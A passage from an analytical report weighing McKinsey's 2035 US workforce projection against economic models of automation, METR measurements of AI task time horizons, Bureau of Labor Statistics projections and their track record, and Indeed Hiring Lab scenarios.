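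It is also unclear how much the proposal would change McKinsey's pathway grades. The glossary's definition of pathway quality mentions only the time needed for legally required credentials. If McKinsey follows that definition strictly, the 45 percent of workers with unpaved pathways would have poor options even if no employer asked for an unnecessary degree. Dropping the preference for degrees would help an administrative assistant use a pathway that already has a good grade, but it would not improve the grades of other workers' pathways. However, the glossary also defines barriers as anything that makes a move harder and lowers the quality of a pathway, which could include employers' preferences.

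Kutcher and Catlin suggest that, for the 38 percent of jobs with legal requirements, states remove some licensing rules and let short qualifications add up to longer ones. This could help a home health aide become a nursing assistant and later a nurse without starting again each time, though nursing would still take years of training.

### The 770,000 moves a year

Kutcher and Catlin's figure of 770,000 workers a year counts only moves between occupational groups. In total, 11 million workers may need to change occupations over the decade, or about 1.1 million a year. Estrada described the 770,000 as workers who may need to change occupations, which makes it sound like the total. Gioino was closer to McKinsey's meaning, describing the moves as jumps to an entirely different field, such as from retail to healthcare.

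McKinsey puts the 770,000 at 3.6 times the historical rate, so that rate must be about 214,000 a year. That is about one in 800 workers in a workforce of 170 million, and at that pace only about one in 20 would change groups during a 40-year career. Many more people than that go from waiting tables to office work, or from sales into management. McKinsey is probably counting something narrower, such as the net shift of employment between groups, in which a clerk who becomes a driver cancels out a driver who becomes a clerk. If so, the projection means that employment will shift between groups 3.6 times as fast as in the past, not that 3.6 times as many people will change fields.

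The pandemic is the nearest recent comparison. Gioino reported that about 788,000 workers a year made similar moves between 2019 and 2022, with no lasting damage, according to McKinsey. That shows the labour market can cope with the projected pace for a while. But Kutcher and Catlin say that surge lasted only a year or two, whereas the new one would continue for at least a decade. Three years at 788,000 comes to 2.4 million moves, less than a third of the 7.7 million McKinsey projects.

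In 2021 and 2022 employers were hiring quickly as the economy reopened, and many people who changed fields did so for better pay. A clerk whose occupation is shrinking has less choice about when to leave and may have to accept lower pay. Americans also switch employers less often than they did around 2000, although switching rose briefly during the pandemic.

Some moves between BLS groups may be easier than the classification implies. Brookings' *Moving Up* (2021) used an algorithm to sort occupations by the moves workers actually make, and identified 15 clusters that workers often move within but rarely leave. These clusters don't necessarily match the BLS groups. Going from waiting tables to selling clothes, for example, means changing BLS groups, from food service to sales, but may be an ordinary move within a cluster. Going from a shop to a building site is more likely to mean changing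 both group and cluster.

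## What economic theory says about automation and total employment

Workers can move out of shrinking occupations only if other occupations grow. Economic theory does not guarantee that new demand for labour will match the demand that automation removes. In the past it mostly has, for reasons economists understand fairly well, but those reasons may not hold for a technology that might do nearly all kinds of work.

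### Three effects of automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) models production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the remaining human tasks (the productivity effect). Separately, new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines.

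Suppose an insurance office employs ten people, and software takes over the claims sorting that three of them did. Premiums then fall, which attracts enough new customers to occupy two people, and a third checks the software's decisions, so the office still employs ten. If the software had cost nearly as much as the three clerks, premiums would hardly have fallen and few new customers would have come. A technology that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces is therefore worse for employment than a much cheaper one.

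New tasks have not always arrived fast enough. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

McKinsey's projection relies on the second and third effects more than its figure for new occupations suggests. New occupations supply at most about 2 million of the 41 million added jobs. But McKinsey defines "displacement" more narrowly than the two economists do, leaving out the 58 million jobs' worth of automated hours that it counts as augmentation. People must fill those hours with more of their old work or with new tasks.

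### How much sales have to grow

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 percent.

A tax firm might prepare 1,000 returns a year, spending four hours on each and charging $200. That takes 4,000 hours of work. If software halves the time to two hours and the price also halves, to $100, the firm has to sell 2,000 returns to keep the same staff. With a constant price elasticity of demand *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power *e*, and total hours are twice the number of returns sold.

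| Elasticity | Returns sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 2,828 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 5,657 |

Employment stays level when the price elasticity of demand is exactly 1. Demand for tax returns is probably much less elastic than that, because few people want a second one. Demand for food is similar, which is why farms employ a small fraction of the workers they once did. Demand for legal advice may be more elastic, since many people who could use a lawyer can't afford one.

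The example is favourable to workers because the price falls by the same proportion as the labour. If wages were only 60 percent of the firm's costs, halving the labour would cut the price by 30 percent, to $140. Sales would still have to double, which would require an elasticity of about 1.9. And if the firm had no serious competitors, it could leave the price at $200 and keep the savings as profit.

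Total employment can stay the same even when the firm shrinks, because customers who spend less on tax returns spend more on other things. At an elasticity of 0.5, they spend about $141,400 on tax returns instead of $200,000, which leaves $58,600 to spend elsewhere. If every $50 of that pays for an hour of someone's work, as it did at the tax firm, it pays for 1,172 hours. With the 2,828 hours at the firm, the total is 4,000, the same as before.

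That result depends on how customers spend the money. If they spent half of the $58,600 on products that need almost no labour, such as software subscriptions, total work would fall to about 3,400 hours. So no single elasticity determines employment in the country as a whole. Employment holds up if people with money keep spending enough of it on goods and services that other people produce.

### Baumol's argument for care and building

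The American economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that services become more expensive compared with manufactured goods when their productivity grows more slowly. His best-known example was a string quartet, which needs the same four players and the same number of minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has still risen, because people who could earn more in a factory or an office won't play for an 1800s wage. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, which take less labour to make every year.

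The same process moves workers between industries. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 50 making goods and 50 providing care. Each worker produces one unit, and people always want equal amounts of both. If productivity doubles in goods but doesn't change in care, about 33 workers can make 67 units of goods while the other 67 provide 67 units of care. People have a third more of both, but care now costs twice as much relative to goods, and a third of the goods workers have had to move to care jobs.

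This is a good argument for part of McKinsey's projected mix. An aide can help only so many people out of bed in a morning, and productivity in construction has long grown slowly. As other things become cheaper, a larger share of spending and employment should go to care and building. The argument gives less support to the projected growth in management. Managers' work is mostly reading, writing, planning and talking, and AI could make them much more productive.

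Baumol's argument explains the mix of jobs better than the total number. The example assumes that all 100 workers have jobs at the end. Two further conditions must hold for work with slow productivity growth to absorb people from other kinds of work.

One condition is that people can do the work better or more cheaply than machines. Care has been slow to change because machines have been bad at it. If a robot could help someone out of bed safely, productivity in care would rise quickly. The other condition is that buyers have enough income. A retired couple needs savings, a pension, family or a public programme to pay for an aide. Government programmes pay for much of American care, partly out of taxes on wages. If a growing share of national income went to the owners of AI systems, those programmes might run short of money even if the country were rich enough to employ many more aides, unless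 Congress taxed the new income.

### When machines can do almost every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) examine what happens when machines come close to doing all human work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them. People can do all of the tasks, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as technology improves.

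Korinek and Suh find that if the amount of capital stays the same, automation at first raises wages and later lowers them. The table illustrates why with a numerical version of their model, in which all the numbers are invented. It assumes that a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do, and that tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). The wage is in units of output per worker.

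| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 3 machines per worker | Wage with 6 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 percent | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| 50 percent | 2.25 | 2.94 |
| 75 percent | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 90 percent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Early automation helps workers because machines take over some tasks and free people for the others, so the economy produces more of everything. Eventually too many people compete for too few human tasks. Some have to go back to work that machines can also do, and from then on a worker earns no more than a machine. With three machines per worker, this happens at 75 percent automation, and with six, at 86 percent. Investment in more machines postpones the fall in wages, which is why the two economists describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

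They simulate four scenarios. In the first, some tasks will always be too complex for machines, automation advances steadily, and wages keep rising at about the usual pace for rich countries. In the second and third, machines can do everything after 20 years or after five, and wages collapse as that point approaches, even though output grows about ten times as fast as in the first. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large amount of office work but a long tail of harder tasks remains, and wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up.

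The fourth scenario is the most relevant for a projection that ends in 2035. It is quite close to the mix of work McKinsey expects, with heavy automation in offices and much less in healthcare. But McKinsey projects better-paid jobs on average, whereas Korinek and Suh find a period of much lower wages.

They also doubt that new tasks offer workers lasting protection. Writing instructions for AI systems was a new job a few years ago, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading the result, judging it and trying again, all of which people did before. If machines learn to do these components, they can do the new job as soon as it appears. Ramírez and colleagues expect AI to create jobs "we cannot yet imagine", as earlier technologies did. But those technologies could do only a small part of what people do, so they are a weaker precedent for one that can do most of it.

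People might keep some jobs because others prefer to have a human do them. Korinek and Suh suggest priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic" jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

### Restrepo's case that people would still have work

In a later solo paper, *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a less gloomy conclusion about wages. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, is essential for continued economic growth. Supplementary work, such as live theatre, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He argues that AI will eventually take over all bottleneck work, because relying on a fixed number of people to do it would hold back the rest of the economy. AI may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computing power would be more useful elsewhere.

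Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo's own wording is weaker, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

In his model, pay depends on what it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If the computing power to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's time costs $30, the bookkeeper can't earn more than $30 an hour for long. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, but they stop rising with the economy. When all work is bottleneck work, the model reduces to a simple formula:

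output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

Here A is the output from one unit of computing power. If the two amounts in brackets are equal, workers receive half of national income. If computing power then grows to 99 times the workers' equivalent, their share falls to 1 percent, although their total pay in dollars stays the same.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't be lower than they were before AI. If they were, workers could set up an economy without AI and earn what they used to. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers in the separate economy also needed land, energy or machinery, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the loss would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of these resources.

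This result is compatible with the wage collapse in the other model because the two papers start from different points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power, which corresponds to the top row of the table, where the wage is 1.00. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines help raise the wage to a peak of 2.25 before it falls back to 1.00. American workers already use many machines, so a guarantee that they won't be worse off than people with none is not very reassuring.

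The supply of computing power also affects how sudden the change would be. When it is scarce, Restrepo finds, automation is gradual, total wages rise throughout and workers have time to move. When it is plentiful and each advance in software spreads at once, some workers suddenly lose income while others, whose tasks AI can't yet do, earn large premiums. He gives the world's computing capacity as about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and that of one human brain as 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. Using the lower brain figure, matching 170 million American workers would take about 1,700 times the world's capacity. If capacity doubled every year from 2023, it would reach that level around 2034, or around 2040 using the higher figure. This estimate is very rough, since software needn't imitate a brain to do a clerk's job, but it suggests that computing power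 could remain scarce for much of the decade.

Restrepo's examples don't fit McKinsey's list of growing occupations well. His possible bottlenecks include sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure and making decisions, which cover much of construction and management. His examples of supplementary work include customer support, where McKinsey expects AI to replace people in routine tasks. He doesn't exempt healthcare either, arguing that an AI doctor with enough computing power could make up for lacking a human touch. His examples are only illustrative and concern the very long run, but anyone who expects AGI early in the 2030s has little reason to think McKinsey's growing occupations are the ones safe from automation.

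In *Discussion*, a conference response to the paper, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praised its economic definition of AGI for making rigorous debate possible. Evidence from AI research itself challenges the idea of bottlenecks more directly. Many economists expected that more research labour would achieve little without more computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress at one company without hitting that limit, which rules out the strongest versions of the view. He thinks the limit could still appear later. His evidence comes from a laboratory where AI is both the product and the main tool, so it may not apply to other workplaces, such as hospitals.

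In both models, everyone who wants to work at the market wage has a job, so automation harms workers through low pay rather than unemployment. In practice, pay can fall only so far. If a machine can do a job for $6 an hour, an employer can't legally hire someone at that rate where the minimum wage is higher, and many people would rather retire or live on a partner's income than accept it. A projection of the number of jobs in 2035 therefore shows little about how well workers will be doing without a wage forecast, and McKinsey's sorting of jobs into wage fifths doesn't provide one.

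### Whether the projection can survive the pace of AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the doubling continued at that rate, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, by late 2028.

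The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Beyond 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks doesn't explain recent progress.

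A larger problem is that the tests favour work a computer can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly check them. Much of a manager's work is hard to check quickly, which supports McKinsey's view that AI will more often assist managers than replace them, at least for now.

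Companies' own records suggest that AI does less well on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's tests. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed for the same models and 41 times those Google observed. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' data implied roughly 10 minutes. Impossible tasks, a problem critics raised and Naam responded to, may explain some of this gap. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible, no system can succeed at 80 percent of them. But a gap this wide is still a good reason not to translate METR's hours directly into jobs.

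In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed about how likely AI was to speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil put it at around 20 percent, mainly because he doubted that better AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with a fixed amount of computing power. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

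Even Erdil, the sceptic in that discussion, thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after it, so he must give some real probability to its coming before 2035. None of McKinsey's scenarios for 2035 covers that case, since even the most pessimistic has only 16 million workers changing occupation.

Forecasts of AI can also be too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) says she had predicted in January that time horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative, after a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Her colleagues reported 27 hours in November, close to her original guess, although the newer tasks were harder and the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

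### Capability, adoption and robots

Employers may not use AI for everything it can do in a test. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but calls it naive to assume that a system as capable as GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He argues that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. A new clerk who is corrected after a mistake will remember the correction, but someone may have to correct an AI system every time, or rebuild the procedure around it.

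McKinsey's base case already assumes fast adoption, with employers automating more than half of all work hours by 2035. If AI continues to improve at anything like its recent pace, it will be able to do nearly all office tasks by then. The number of office and management jobs would then depend mainly on how fast employers reorganise, what the law requires a person to do and what customers will accept. These change slowly, and some may not change enough in ten years. Still, they are weaker grounds for projecting growth in management jobs than the belief that AI can't do the work.

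Physical work is better protected, though the evidence about robots is much thinner. METR's time horizons come largely from software tasks and don't measure how quickly robots are improving. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be rapid progress, but it is still a long way from home care, where a robot that drops an elderly person could kill them. Building sites are also difficult because the layout, the weather and the people in the way change every day.

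Once robots could do the work safely, their cost would do little to protect jobs. A care robot that cost $50,000, lasted five years and worked 4,000 hours a year would cost $2.50 an hour before power and repairs, compared with about $17 for a home health aide on the median wage. Even at half a person's speed, the robot would be far cheaper. But manufacturers would first have to build the robots in large numbers. Each would work the hours of about two full-time aides, so replacing a million aides would take about 500,000 robots, and regulators, insurers and families would have to trust them. Much of that would have to happen in the last few years of the decade, which makes McKinsey's projected growth in care and construction more credible for 2035 than for 2045.

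## Government projections for 2035 and the record of earlier forecasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes new ten-year employment projections every year, the closest official counterpart to McKinsey's work. Policymakers and state agencies use them to plan training. The latest edition, *Employment Projections* (2026), came out on 27 August, a month before *Workforce in motion*. It projects that total employment will rise from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, a gain of 5.9 million or 3.5 percent, compared with growth of 10.9 percent in the previous decade.

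The BLS projections describe what would happen under certain assumptions, and the BLS doesn't call them a forecast. Two of those assumptions, about full employment and the pace of technology, limit what the projections can show about AI.

### From population to occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Methods Overview* sets out six steps. BLS staff first project the labour force from the Census Bureau's population figures. They put the result into a commercial model of the economy, which produces totals for gross domestic product (GDP) and employment. Third, they divide GDP into what households, businesses, governments and foreign customers will buy. They then use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how much each industry must produce to meet that demand. For example, a home care agency needs vehicles, software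 and insurance, so more home care means more output in all three. Fifth, they estimate each industry's hours of work from its output, its wages relative to its prices, and the trend over time. Finally, they divide each industry's jobs among about 800 occupations.

An occupation can grow because its industry grows or because it makes up a larger share of the industry's jobs. If hospitals went from 1,000 jobs to 1,100 while clerks fell from 10 percent of the staff to 8 percent, the number of clerks would drop from 100 to 88. The economists choose the new share after reading research, interviewing experts and looking at past data, so it depends partly on their judgement.

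The first step largely determines the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the labour force will grow 3.2 percent, from 170.8 million to 176.3 million, by 2035. It expects 2 million fewer workers aged 16 to 24 and almost 2.7 million more aged 65 and over. The bureau also expects the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.4 to 61.1 percent. If the share stayed at 62.4 percent, there would be about 3.7 million more workers in 2035.

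The BLS would project a steeper decline if it didn't also expect older people to work more. It projects that participation among people aged 65 to 74 will rise from 26.7 to 29.1 percent, and that it will also rise among those just younger and older. If participation stayed at today's rates, the labour force in 2035 would have about 2.6 million fewer people over 55, which is nearly half of the projected increase.

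### Why the BLS total can't show job losses from AI

The BLS assumes full employment in 2035. It calculates the number of jobs by taking the labour force, subtracting the people who are briefly between jobs, and making a small adjustment for people with more than one job. The projections therefore can't show a national shortage of jobs or workers.

If AI let every industry produce 10 percent more per hour, the BLS method would give 10 percent more output and the same number of jobs. AI could change the mix of jobs by raising productivity more in some industries than in others, but the BLS says it has no data to estimate such differences. It assumes that productivity will grow as it has in the past, and adjusts its projections for individual occupations only where it finds convincing evidence.

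The BLS acknowledges that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much more rapidly than before. Recent progress in AI makes that a serious possibility for 2035. The method would give much the same total whatever effect AI had, so the projected gain of 5.9 million jobs is not evidence that AI will leave total employment intact.

The occupational figures include some judgements about AI. Bureau of Labor Statistics staff used published scores of AI exposure to pick occupations for closer research, according to their slides, *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections*. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says most of the resulting changes are in computing, business administration, legal services, and arts and media. According to an article on the previous edition, for 2024 to 2034, the bureau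 expected AI to make medical secretaries faster at billing, yet still projected 4.2 percent more of them because demand for healthcare was growing. It projected a 5.1 percent fall in the number of claims adjusters, who can now use software to estimate damage from photographs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes a new ranking that sorts occupations into four levels of exposure to AI. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that 206 occupations are in the top category, including web developers and customer service representatives. That is about a quarter of the 831 occupations covered. The ranking combines three measures of what AI could do with two based on how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The first three reflect AI as it was no later than mid-2023, so they are very out of date. The bureau warns that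 exposure is not a forecast of job losses.

### Growth in care, losses in offices and shops

The BLS expects private healthcare and social assistance to add 2.2 million jobs, about 37 percent of the national gain. This is growth of 9.5 percent, compared with 25.5 percent over the previous ten years. The BLS projects the fastest growth of any occupation, 41 percent, for nurse practitioners, who can do some of a doctor's work. But they would add far fewer jobs than home health and personal care aides, for whom Axios reported a gain of 847,300. In the previous edition of the projections, 40 percent growth for nurse practitioners came to only 128,400 jobs.

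The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the construction industry will add 410,700 jobs, a rise of 5.0 percent, after growing 27.9 percent in the last decade. There will be many more openings than that, because builders retire or change careers. The bureau expects about 587,000 openings a year in construction and extraction occupations. Growth in those occupations averaged only about 39,000 jobs a year in the previous edition of the projections, so a displaced worker who moves into construction would usually be replacing someone.

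Office and administrative support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any occupational group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists cashiers first, with 200,600 fewer jobs, followed by general office clerks (156,200), customer service representatives (141,800) and secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices (114,100). The fastest declines are in smaller occupations, including word processors and typists (34 percent) and data entry keyers (26 percent). Retail salespersons are projected to lose only 14,000 of 4 million jobs.

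The BLS's ten-year projection of national job growth changes from one edition to the next. The trade magazine ENR reported a projected gain of 6.7 million jobs for 2023 to 2033. A year later the BLS had lowered its ten-year projection to 5.2 million, and it has now raised it to 5.9 million.

### Where McKinsey agrees with the BLS

The table compares the two projections for the kinds of work McKinsey emphasises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures for management and transportation come from its *Employment by major occupational group*, which covers 2024 to 2034. The other figures cover 2025 to 2035.

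| Kind of work | BLS, change in jobs | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | +8.0 percent | Healthcare among the largest gains |
| Healthcare support | +13.3 percent | Healthcare among the largest gains |
| Construction | +5.0 percent (industry) | Among the largest gains |
| Management | +6.1 percent | Among the largest gains |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0 percent | Largest losses |
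| Sales | −1.4 percent | Among the largest losses |
| Transportation | +4.1 percent | Among the largest losses |

The BLS and McKinsey agree on the direction of every group except transportation. The BLS expects online shopping to create more work for drivers and warehouse staff. It projected 235,000 more stockers and order fillers from 2024 to 2034. McKinsey expects automation to outweigh that growth. Self-driving lorries and warehouse robots could prove McKinsey right, but only if companies deploy them widely within ten years.

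The agreement between the two projections is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. McKinsey uses Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data on jobs and occupations, and may have taken its employment total from the BLS too. The BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 says the agency can't check its occupational projections against anyone else's, because all comparable ones are "in some way derived from BLS projections". If McKinsey's projection of healthcare growth began as a BLS estimate, citing both counts the same evidence twice. The ageing of the population supports each projection, regardless of whether the other agrees.

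The McKinsey and BLS projections have similar net job gains but very different amounts of disruption. McKinsey projects that 11 million workers will leave shrinking occupations. In the BLS projection, the 30 occupations with the largest declines lose about 1.3 million jobs in total, and no other occupation loses more than about 13,000. Even if 200 more occupations each lost that many, the total would be under 4 million. Most of the extra disruption in McKinsey's projection comes from its own estimate of what AI and robots will do, which BLS figures can't confirm.

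### A smaller labour force and more unemployment

Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, does not assume full employment or a growing labour force. It projects that the labour force will shrink by 5.9 million workers, or 3.7 percent, by 2032 as the last of the baby boomers reach retirement age. It then expects a partial recovery, with the labour force 1.2 million smaller in 2040 than in 2025.

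Its model divides the economy into ten sectors. Employers and job seekers take time to find each other, and anyone who changes sector faces retraining, credential requirements and often lower pay. The researchers then run a version without those obstacles. Comparing unemployment in the two versions shows how much of it better training or matching could in principle remove.

The projections cover two scenarios for AI. If AI mostly replaces workers, employment falls by 8.8 million by 2032, from 151 million to 142.2 million. Retirement and low immigration cause nearly three quarters of that loss, and AI causes the rest. Employment then recovers somewhat, but in 2040 it is still 5.6 million below its starting point. If AI mostly assists workers, the loss by 2040 is about 2 million. Unemployment rises by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points by 2040, reaching nearly 8 percent at the high end.

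The increase in unemployment is very uneven across sectors. In the scenario where AI replaces workers, unemployment in 2032 reaches 21.2 percent in the information sector, which includes software publishing and media, 11.8 percent in finance, and 4.2 percent in construction. Hiring Lab gives nursing as an example of why people don't simply move to where the jobs are. Of those who take a new nursing job, 68 percent were already in nursing.

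Hiring Lab's argument is quite close to McKinsey's. Hiring Lab calls the main challenge "labor reallocation, not creation", and expects shortages in healthcare and construction while AI changes office work. But it projects that total employment will fall, and it finds almost no effect of AI on retail, where McKinsey expects some of the largest losses.

Much of the difference between the Hiring Lab and BLS projections comes from their assumptions about the labour force. The BLS expects people in their sixties and seventies to work more than that age group does now, whereas Hiring Lab assumes a wave of retirements between 2026 and 2032. Hiring Lab also assumes net immigration will stay at its reduced 2025 level of 410,000 people a year until 2040. Immigrants accounted for 6.6 million of the 19.2 million jobs added between 2014 and 2024, according to the economist Dean Baker in *Fewer Immigrants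 Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth*.

If McKinsey's "fewer workers" means fewer than today, it projects job growth similar to the BLS figure and a labour supply more like Indeed's.

Hiring Lab's unemployment figures depend heavily on how slowly people move between sectors. The researchers used data from 2024 and 2025 to set the strength of the obstacles to moving, but no sector then had an unemployment rate like the ones they project. If one in five information workers were unemployed, many would accept lower pay or retrain sooner than people do now. The model is also coarse, with only ten sectors, so a hospital's billing clerk counts as part of a sector with shortages. Indeed, like McKinsey, has a business interest in the findings, because it sells job matching and the study recommends better matching.

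### How accurate BLS projections have been

Neal Rosenthal, who ran the BLS projections office, reviewed five decades of the agency's work in *The quality of BLS projections* (1999). He found that the agency had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately, but its accuracy had not improved over time.

More recent evaluations show large errors in projected total employment. For 2014 to 2024, the BLS projected 9.8 million new jobs and assumed 5.2 percent unemployment in 2024, according to a summary in Florida Trend, a business magazine. The economy added 19.6 million jobs, twice as many. The BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* lists 149.1 million projected employees outside agriculture and 158.6 million actual ones, so the projection was 6.0 percent too low. A 6 percent error in 2035 would be more than 10 million jobs, well above the entire gain that either the BLS or McKinsey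 projects.

The projection for 2012 to 2022 was also too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for that decade compares projected growth of 10.8 percent with actual growth of 13.2 percent. The two decades share eight years and the same recovery from the 2008 recession, so these results don't show that BLS projections are always too low. Employment fell from 150.3 million in 2007 to 141.9 million in 2010, and a projection that assumed steady growth to 2010 would have been far too high.

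The Bureau of Labor Statistics has not evaluated the most important input. Its *Projections Evaluations Homepage* says that it did not check its labour force or macroeconomic projections for 2014 to 2024. As a rough comparison, the agency projected a labour force of 163.8 million for 2024, and the actual figure in 2025 was 170.8 million.

The BLS projections for some industries were much further off than the one for total employment. Construction had 8.2 million jobs in 2024 instead of the projected 6.9 million. Transportation and warehousing had 6.7 million instead of 4.8 million, so that projection was 28 percent too low, as online shopping grew. The projection for healthcare and social assistance was only 3.0 percent too low. Construction and healthcare both had more jobs than the BLS had projected, which is mildly encouraging for McKinsey's account of where jobs will grow.

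The BLS does better on direction. It was right about whether occupational groups would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time for 2014 to 2024 and 77 percent for 2012 to 2022. But most groups grow in a growing economy, which makes direction easier to predict. Of the 22 major groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82 percent of the time. With total growth of only about 3 percent in the coming decade, more groups will have growth close to zero, and their direction will be harder to predict.

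The BLS projections are better judged by how well they predict changes in the mix of occupations. The agency compares them with a simple forecast in which every occupation keeps its current share of employment. For each of the 22 occupational groups, it measures the gap between the projected and actual shares, then adds up the gaps. For 2014 to 2024, the total was 9.6 percentage points for the BLS projections and 11.5 for the simple forecast, so the BLS error was about a sixth smaller. Across detailed occupations, it was only 7 percent smaller.

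The error of the simple rule also shows how much each group's share changed, since the rule assumes no change at all.

| Occupational group | Change in share, 2014–24 | BLS error |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.55 points | 0.04 points |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Management | 2.11 | 2.17 |
| Sales | 1.69 | 1.55 |
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 |

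The BLS was very accurate on healthcare practitioners and construction workers. It did worse than the rule on healthcare support and management, as it also did for 2012 to 2022. Healthcare support is now the fastest-growing group in the BLS projection, and management is one of the three areas where McKinsey expects the most growth, so both projections deserve some caution for these groups. Changes in how the BLS surveys and classifies occupations may explain part of these errors.

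Office work's share of employment fell by about 2 points, and the BLS projected less than a third of that decline. Its projection for 2012 to 2022 was no better. The agency tended to underestimate the move away from office work even before AI could do much of it, so its projected loss of 4 percent by 2035 is probably too small.

When total employment grows slowly, such a shift eliminates more jobs. A group whose share of employment fell from 12 to 10 percent between 2014 and 2024 would have lost about 1 million jobs, because the total was growing quickly. The same fall between 2025 and 2035 would eliminate 2.8 million. Office and administrative support now has about 18.8 million jobs, or 11 percent of the total. If its share fell by another 2.07 percentage points by 2035, it would lose about 3 million jobs, four times the BLS figure, even if AI did not speed up the decline.

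Any share of employment that one group gains is lost by others, so half of the 11.5 points, or about 5.7 percent of employment, moved between groups from 2014 to 2024. At the 2024 total, that is nearly 10 million jobs, compared with McKinsey's figure of 7.7 million workers changing occupational group. McKinsey calls its projected pace 3.6 times the historical rate, but it may be counting only groups that lost jobs outright, and few groups did while total employment grew by 13 percent.

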